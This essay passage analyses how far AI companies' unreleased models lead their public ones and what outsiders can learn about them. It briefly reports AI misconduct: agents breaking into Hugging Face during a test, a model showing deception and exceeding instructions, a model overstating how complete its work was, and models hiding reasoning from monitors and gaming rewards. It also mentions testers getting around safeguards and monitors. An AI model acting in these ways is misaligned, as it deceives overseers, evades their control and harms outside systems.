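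Anthropic has since judged that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that moved the whole trend line up, and that progress then returned to roughly its earlier rate. If so, progress at the internal frontier was uneven in early 2026, at least at this one company. The jump would have happened inside the company, rather than appearing only because steady private improvements were released in batches, and the staged release would have spread it out for everyone else.

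### Model 2

Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, which cover models it has not released. The 14 August 2026 edition, which covers events up to 15 July, describes two models, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely, even internally. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better for the company's own work. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic repeated on 1 September that it had no plans to release Model 2.

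Model 2's lead depends on the test. Anthropic built the CoBench evaluation from real technical problems that its engineers had already solved. A model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the solution, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Model 2's score is a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's to that mark.

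On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, however, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead, or about five weeks of progress at the old rate.

The index covers many kinds of ability, while CoBench covers one kind of work at one company. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 broad general skills, since it was building the model for internal purposes. A specialised model would do well on CoBench and gain little on the index.

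The index is also too imprecise to detect a difference of this size reliably. In September, Anthropic's 95 percent interval for Mythos 5 was about nine points wide, from 156.3 to 165.5. Tests that the best models have nearly mastered add to the problem, because a better model can score only slightly higher on them. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models.

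CoBench is also flawed, and differences of a few points on it do not mean much. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. In a later run, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is probably real, since it is nearly three times the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Its 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score more than any other's and exaggerates Model 2's lead.

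thezvi calls Model 2 the world's likely best model and presumes that, for internal purposes, it is multiple releases ahead. The presumption rests on a comparison in the Risk Report, where Anthropic writes that Model 2 is not as big a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But that statement only sets an upper limit, and it would be just as true of a small improvement.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". Developers train such variants to test a new method, data mix or size, and apply what they learn to a later model that they sell. On this account, Model 2 is a by-product of research, not a finished product that Anthropic is holding back. The description fits Model 1 well, since hardly anyone will use it. It is less complete for Model 2, which staff rely on every day, because an exploratory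 model can still be the best tool a company has for some kinds of work.

If developers routinely train many such versions, the best internal models will nearly always be somewhat ahead of the best public ones, even when a company withholds nothing on purpose. The lead may be brief. In September, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as the publicly available Fable 5.1, scored 2.5 points higher on the index than Mythos 5. That is more than Model 2's lead of 1.5 points, if that lead is also over Mythos 5. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time it adds models and both differences are well within the margin of error. Still, it suggests that publicly available models caught up with Model 2 in general ability within about seven weeks of the date the Risk Report covers. There is no such evidence for Anthropic's internal engineering work, where Model 2's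 lead was larger.

Some of Model 2's ability may also reach customers indirectly, because Anthropic uses it to generate data, and developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote.

### How much internal models speed up research

A private lead matters more if it helps a company extend that lead. Anthropic has published more about this than most developers. In its August Risk Report, it said that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in its production software. It also said that AI assistance speeds up its research significantly but does not yet double the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

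The factor of two comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In September the company reported that it still saw no sustained doubling, but it did see early signs of acceleration. It also said that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent speed-up. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed many of the measurements from the public version of the report.

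Individual workers report much larger gains. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of their answers). This estimate and the company's figure can both be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI makes people four times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the other half, the whole job takes 62.5 percent as long, so they work 1.6 times as fast overall. AI would have to speed up two thirds of the work fourfold to double the overall pace. Even then, the research might not go twice as fast, because experiments also have to wait for computing power.

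Google DeepMind gave a small example of the same effect in 2025. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up one component of Gemini's training software by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

The survey may also overstate the gains. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommended in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic reword its staff surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answers. METR's own study of AI's effect on coding found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The true speed-up for coding is probably between 1.2 and 4 times, which is a wide range.

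The capabilities index is an independent but weak check on whether AI has doubled the pace of research. If it had, one might expect scores to climb faster, but apart from the jump to Mythos Preview they have risen at about the same rate as before. Anthropic said in April that it could attribute that jump to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

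AI may be helping even when progress follows a straight line, because each further step may be getting harder to find. Anthropic believes that internal use of its models has been a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate of progress. If so, the models are already making research faster than people could manage alone, even though the trend looks normal. Rivals without comparable tools would see their own progress slow, and might wrongly conclude that the field was running out of ideas.

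METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, with ten working days of access and scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied. The model was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it remained below expert level on tasks that depend on judgement, such as open-ended research. METR suspected that the model could not fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it, because much of that work gives only sparse feedback on whether an idea is good. Anthropic's staff also complained that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and that it exaggerated how complete its work was.

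### Reports of much stronger models

In late 2026 there were also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far stronger than anything on sale. These reports are hard to compare with the measurements because "far stronger" can describe very different leads. When Mythos Preview leaked in March, Anthropic called it a step change, and it later scored about six months ahead of the previous trend. Model 2 was described in equally strong terms in August, but its lead on the general index was about five weeks.

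A result can be better evidence of a model's ability than a description of the model. OpenAI's unreleased model certainly did something no one had done before when it produced the Navier–Stokes proof. But the proof took thousands of agents, so it is weak evidence of how much better the model would be at ordinary work, or of whether a customer could afford to run that many agents.

Of the evidence here, only the scores that developers publish give the size of a lead, but developers choose the tests and when to report them. The August Risk Report left out anything that Anthropic's staff started using after 15 July. Outside testers can correct for some of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR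 avoided inviting comparisons between them.

Known release lags allow a rough estimate of the lead. If a developer improves steadily by about 15.5 index points a year and releases its models three and a half months late, its internal models will be about 4.5 points ahead of its public ones. With GPT-4's lag of seven months, the lead would be 9 points, slightly more than Mythos Preview's jump. Ordinary release delays can therefore explain a lead of several months, and an unreleased model can be much stronger than the public ones simply because it is newer. A lead of a year or more would require a much longer delay or another jump like the one in February.

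Some of the models in such reports are soon released. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. By December, the company was selling Astra models to the public.

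## Why do companies hold capability back, and what pushes them to release it?

Part of every release lag is the time it takes to test a model and prepare it for customers. The rest depends on whether the company chooses to sell a strong new model, offer it to a few partners or keep it for its own staff. Private slack grows when the company keeps it.

### What researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They asked, among other things, whether companies would sell models that can contribute meaningfully to developing leading AI systems.

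The team invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven had written papers on AI that improves AI or on similar subjects, eight came from related workshops at two large conferences, and ten came through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so earlier, and nine were academics.

The paper counts their expectations in two ways. Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The second count covers the 20 who gave a clear answer about AI companies and research-capable models. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave answers in between, such as that it would vary by company. The first count is broader, since it includes governments and a gradual trend,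 so many of those six are probably among the 17. At least one other person must be too, because ten and six make only 16. The second count is the better guide to what people expected of companies.

The researchers gave these reasons:

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Holding back | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Holding back | 10 |
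| Security, and fear that the capability will spread | Holding back | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers' expertise in their own fields | Release | 4 |
| Secrets get out anyway | Release | 3 |

One person could mention several reasons, including reasons on both sides. Field sorted the answers into these categories without a second reader to check them.

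We can infer little about AI researchers in general from this sample. About six in seven of the people invited did not take part, and those who did had mostly written about automated AI research or knew someone who had. Field and colleagues looked for sceptics, which helps, but 25 people are too few for reliable percentages. The interviews are more useful as a list of motives.

Government intervention, one of those motives, has since worked in the opposite direction. Participants who expected governments to intervene mostly imagined them forcing companies to open up, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself. In 2026, the US government instead restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and put export controls on Claude Fable, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*.

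### Selling computing power or keeping it

A chip serving a customer cannot run research at the same time. One former employee of a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

Suppose, for illustration, that customers pay $200,000 to use that same $100,000 of computing power. A company that sells it to them gives up $1,000,000 worth of research for $200,000, so it is $800,000 worse off. It should stop selling once the research is worth more than customers will pay, which in this example means more than twice what the computing power costs.

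AI companies still sell a great deal of computing capacity, partly because they run out of highly valuable research uses for it. Suppose a company has ten blocks of computing power that cost $100,000 each and can be sold for $200,000 each. The first block used for research produces $1,000,000 of value, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on down to $100,000 for the tenth. The company should keep the first four blocks and sell the last five, while the fifth is worth $200,000 either way. It would stop selling altogether only if the tenth block were worth more than $200,000 in research. That would take a model more than twice as useful to researchers, with the first block worth over 20 times its cost. The interviewee's tenfold figure, if it describes the best use, is therefore compatible with a company that sells half its capacity.

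Another reason to sell is that the company can spend the revenue on more chips. If it sells a block of computing power for $200,000, it can buy two blocks for later research in place of one now. Let m be the revenue from each dollar of computing power, r the value of the research that a dollar could do now, and d the share of that value that survives the wait for new chips. Using the block for research now is worth r per dollar, and selling it first is worth m × d × r, so the company should sell whenever m × d is greater than 1. The value of the research cancels out because a better research model makes the later chips more valuable too. With m at 2, the company should sell unless waiting destroys at least half the value.

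On this reasoning, a company with a model that is very good at research would stop selling it only if the company also couldn't buy more chips at a reasonable price, or was in such a hurry that research done next year would be worth much less than research done now. Both conditions are plausible in a close race towards AI that improves itself.

Actual prices seem high enough to give companies some reason to sell. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, notes that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has overtaken its computing costs. If those costs include the chips it uses for research, Anthropic must be selling computing power for well over what that power costs.

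The salary comparison probably overstates the value of keeping the chips, because it values research at what people would charge to do it, and extra labour is worth less when experiments have to wait for computing power. But it also leaves out the harm a company may do itself by selling to its rivals, which would make keeping the chips worth more.

### Rivals, reputation and existing products

Rivals can harm a company that releases a model by using it to speed up their own research or by distilling it. One doctoral student in the interviews expected companies to respond by training a large model, never releasing it, and distilling it themselves into cheaper models for sale. Anthropic chose another compromise with Fable 5, selling the model but withholding its help with frontier AI development.

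A model may also contain its owner's secrets. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe a coding assistant that Google trained on its internal data and offers only to its engineers. If Google sold it, customers might extract parts of Google's code from it. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to guard such systems more closely as the systems get better at research, because selling them would give competitors the same help.

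Google's earlier chatbots show how concern for reputation can delay a release. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but decided not to offer a public demonstration until it had looked further into safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and opened it to the public only in a limited trial that began in August 2022. Two of the engineers behind the work, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company.

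Google held back from releasing a chatbot for about three years while no rival offered anything similar. OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's, so the company had to move more cautiously. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them. It is unclear how much this influenced the decision, because Google's stated reasons were safety and quality. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT.

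### The Astra delay

Companies have an incentive to describe any delay as a safety measure, since that sounds better than unfinished work or a shortage of chips. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is a useful case because the company published what it stopped doing and some of what it lost as a result.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its research systems more secure. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that new tests of Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety rules define this roughly as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them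 without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and acknowledges that the measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August.

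On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the critical threshold and said the new safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to selected organisations, and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

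The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown. The release came 27 days after the August announcement. Adding the full two weeks of the earlier pause gives an upper estimate of about six weeks, which is short compared with the release lags of other models.

OpenAI soon held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company had found high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond its instructions without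 checking back. Customers got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the planned October date.

Safety was probably a real motive in both cases, because OpenAI gave up research time as well as sales. Anthropic, its main competitor, judged the risks differently. A week after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No law forced either decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

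### Holding back and not building

OpenAI's August measures combined a release delay with a training pause, which have different effects on private slack. Delaying a release widens the gap between the internal and public frontiers because the finished model stays inside the company. Pausing training keeps that gap from growing because it also stops the internal frontier from rising, at least at that company.

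*Beware delaying public deployment*, from about June 2026, recommends that companies not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. It argues that a dangerous AI would get its goals from whichever internal model helped to build it, so a check just before public release comes too late. Delay also leaves the public and governments knowing less about what AI can do, and fewer people sharing in its power. The essay accepts that delay reduces misuse in the short term and that release helps rivals with their own research. It suggests that safeguards like Anthropic's, which block frontier AI research, might reduce that help to rivals.

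A company can also avoid building a particular ability. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Two weeks later, it let anyone download the model. Classifiers would have been poor protection because whoever runs a downloaded model can remove them.

This leaves less slack to hide. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic could give every customer the full hacking ability in a day by switching off the classifiers. Moonshot would have to train its model further, unless it also kept a version trained on the material, which would give it some private slack. Others may be able to train the missing ability into the downloaded model, but that slack would be public.

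### Can a company afford to hold back?

Skeptics of secret models usually argue that AI companies need too much money to leave a good model unsold. A startup founder in the interviews said that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, March 2026) quoted a critic who said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

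Anthropic's finances, which the company disclosed in October 2026, are a test of the objection. They appear in its Form S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (the blogger cited earlier as thezvi), calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At the founder's $20 billion a year, that would last more than six years. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which includes the full 15 weeks between staff first using Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Holding back its best model did not leave the company short of money, so the objection is false if taken literally.

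It contains some truth, though. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times its cash, and needs enormous sales to pay for that. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. He blames this partly on customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a company's sales suffer quickly when its public models fall behind a rival's.

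A company that holds back its best model loses much less money than one with nothing competitive to sell, because it still earns money from its older models. The financial pressure to release depends on what rivals are selling, and it is weakest for a company with a large lead. If a company's internal models are six months ahead of the best model any rival offers, it can sell something slightly better than the rival's model, keep nearly six months of progress to itself and lose few customers.

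Investors have limited power to force a release. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will choose most of the board. Investors can still complain or refuse to buy more shares. Some wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to a report relayed by Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

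The same competition makes it harder to stop training. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that the company would lose to its rivals without this, and that it will slow development only if the whole industry does. A company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead, but it may extend that lead by keeping a model for its own researchers. Financial pressure therefore discourages pauses in training more than it discourages secrecy.

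### The debate over keeping models inside for good

By November 2026, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to do more than delay releases. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and that both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether.

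They had two main worries. Models that learn from rewards become better at cheating to earn them, and may bypass safety rules to do so. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or misdescribed it when they were supposed to write it out for the people monitoring them. Several of the people Mills spoke to also feared that executives would put profits first. Employees who feared a release had more reason to talk to a reporter than those who didn't, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common these views are.

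OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said whether it would release its future models or keep them internal.

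Anthropic's point is persuasive because an internal model can do harm without being sold. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Keeping a model internal mainly prevents misuse by customers and copying by rivals. It protects much less against a model that deceives its developers, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice the deception.

Some people involved would keep the frontier models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already uses Model 2 heavily without planning to sell it, and one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A company could sell such results, or software that its best model wrote, and earn money from a model that no customer ever uses. This would weaken the main financial reason for release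 and protect the company's lead from distillation.

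## What can outsiders find out about unreleased models?

If a company sells only the results of its best model, outsiders have to judge the model from those results and other evidence. They can read what developers publish, listen to the few reviewers to whom developers give access, follow leaks and count chips. Each source covers only part of what a company has, and most are late.

### What developers report about themselves

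System cards normally come out on the day of a release, so outsiders learn little from them about models that are still unreleased. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful, since the public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic described it in one.

These reports are weeks out of date when they appear. Anthropic (2025) finished its first one, a pilot, on 26 October 2025, using evidence up to 20 August. The delay had shrunk to 30 days by the August 2026 edition. thezvi writes that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. For comparison, OpenAI went from hearing the rumour to publishing its Navier–Stokes proof in one week.

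Anthropic also removes some text from its risk reports before publishing them. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains that Anthropic redacts text that would help people misuse the model, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. In its general risk report of February 2026, Anthropic replaced a whole appendix, including the title, with a note that it was redacted.

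A redaction shows readers where something is missing, but a report can also leave out evidence without marking the gap. The February report's section on automated research contained no specific redactions for outside reviewers to judge, yet it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, including its own AI research tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress.

Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. Anthropic has run classifiers since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the classifiers did not cover its contractors' chats, about 133 million of them, until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic had missed the gap for eleven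 months and had to revise an earlier risk assessment. The February report omitted the gap even though nobody had a commercial reason to hide it.

### When the tests stop measuring

A test is saturated when the best models already get nearly everything right. Saturation makes disclosure less informative even if the developer publishes every score honestly, because readers can't tell whether two models scoring 97 and 98 percent differ a little or a great deal. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, which leaves its report relying mostly on the judgement of its own staff.

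METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how weak a developer's judgement of its own model can be. In February 2026 Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests of independent work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial survey question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

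The lowest answer the 16 employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have been the same whether they all put the chance at 1 percent or at an alarming 40 percent. Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up by direct message with those five but not with the other eleven, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no, and expected the company to correct this.

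The survey's title and introduction also presented it as a way of ruling the capability in or out, and its key table was about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's larger doubt was whether people can estimate such things at all, since developers in its own experiments had judged poorly how much AI helped them.

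METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence. METR had run its own tests, and the model had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research. Evidence from public use exists only for released models. If Anthropic used a similar survey to make the same argument about Model 2, there would be no customer experience to confirm it.

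### Reviewers from outside

An outside reviewer can see much more than the public. For the sabotage report, METR (2026) received the unredacted text along with other internal material, and the company answered more than two dozen of its questions.

The reviews take time, however. METR began its official review of the research section on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for two months, and METR noted that the review's conclusions did not apply to that model.

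The companies also control the terms of outside reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The four companies in METR's later pilot, which covered their most capable internal models, could not block the joint report, but METR says they could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in it. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

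Outsiders with deep access can find flaws that a company has missed. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also note that British and American government testers found ways around OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards after the companies gave them non-public versions. Such testing is much better at finding flaws in safeguards than at showing the public how capable a hidden model is.

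### Leaks, rumours and buildings

Leaks are often the first news of a model, as with Claude Mythos, but they are not a representative sample because companies that handle their documents carelessly leak more. Rumours are even less reliable because they change as people repeat them. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort also reached Buckmaster, through a New York colleague who had heard it from an analyst in Britain. In that version, Anthropic had resolved a major open problem, though the company had no official part in the work.

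Whistleblowers have inside knowledge, but they usually come forward about danger or misconduct. An employee with no complaint has little reason to risk a job to reveal that a model is unusually good. Whistleblowing is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a company is, even where the law protects it.

Physical evidence is the hardest to conceal. Outsiders can see a large data centre from the air, builders and power companies file documents about it, and chipmakers publish their sales. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a company has and roughly when it will have more. Computing power limits the size of the models the company can train and the number of copies it can run.

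An observer cannot tell from the outside of a data centre whether its chips are serving customers, training a new model or running experiments, and a secret method that doubles effective compute changes nothing in a satellite picture. Even a historic result may use too little power to stand out. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", a tiny fraction of the billions the company spends on computing.

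### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Developers sometimes show what a closed model can do, and since 2025 they have favoured mathematics for this. Anyone with the skill or the software can check a proof without access to the model, whereas believing a benchmark score requires trusting whoever ran the test. Open problems also cannot become saturated as tests do, and a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knew.

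In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which 67 of that year's 630 contestants won gold. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that the company did not expect to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Altman wrote that the model was a general language model rather than a special mathematical system, and that GPT-5, due soon, would not have the same ability. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred that GPT-5 might be significantly behind OpenAI's internal models. This was a rare case in which the public knew about such a gap and roughly how long OpenAI expected it to last.

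The next demonstration was a result in research mathematics. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a disproof by an internal general-purpose model. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed however large n becomes. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof.

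By August, both leading companies were publishing such results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented a selection, and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) followed nine days later. An employee had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of these zeros do, up from the previous bound of 41.6 percent. Anthropic said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

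Just over three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked. The central idea came from combining two methods that had already worked in a much simpler setting, so Anthropic may have been right that the August techniques would not be enough. But anyone who took its remark to mean that a proof was far off would have been badly misled.

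### What a demonstration tells people, and what it leaves out

Rivals first learn that something is possible, and sometimes they learn much more. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October. By 16 November, he and Claude had proved a more general form of the hypothesis. By publishing its result, OpenAI helped an employee of its main competitor solve a much more famous problem than any OpenAI had solved.

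Investors and governments can learn about a model's abilities unusually early from a demonstration. Most outsiders learn this long after training ends, but OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof while it was still training the model behind it, eleven days after training began on 28 August. It described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it had released days before.

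Even so, the Riemann proof surprised forecasters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that a group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Forecasts on the site Metaculus still had the Riemann hypothesis being resolved in about 2035, although some of them were probably out of date. Six months of published results had shown that unreleased models were very good at mathematics, but not how much better they would be by November.

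Labs rarely say what a demonstration cost. Solving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, and all the problems OpenAI attempted that week took about 300 billion. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own cost may have been quite different, since nobody outside the company knows what its internal model costs to run. In October it released hundreds of results together, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average one took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its top subscription. A customer could afford that if the model were on sale. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complained that no figure was given for the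 Riemann proof. Alpöge's announcement credited "Claude" without naming a version, so readers could not tell from it whether they could buy the same model.

A success also does not show how often the model fails. A model that solves half the problems it attempts can lead to the same announcement as one that solves one in a thousand. OpenAI has become somewhat better about disclosing this. With the unit distance result, it published a chart of how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing, and with the October results, it published statistics on how many problems it had attempted. But it selected the ten results it presented in August.

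The model's work can be hard to separate from the people's. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's staff passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another and switched to a more fully trained version of the model. Alpöge says he steered the work to the right starting point and Claude then far outpaced him.

The pace of AI progress depends most on how broad AI's abilities are. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI. Williams thinks this may be right, but also that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be unable to plan a wedding. They disagree partly about how much of AI research resembles a proof, which proving more theorems will not settle. It is easy to check whether a change makes training software run faster, but harder to check whether a lab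 chose the right expensive experiment to run.

### What silence means

Companies choose when to publish these results, but outsiders can sometimes learn something even when they publish nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that, if disclosure is free and nobody can lie, outsiders can infer from a company's silence that its results are bad.

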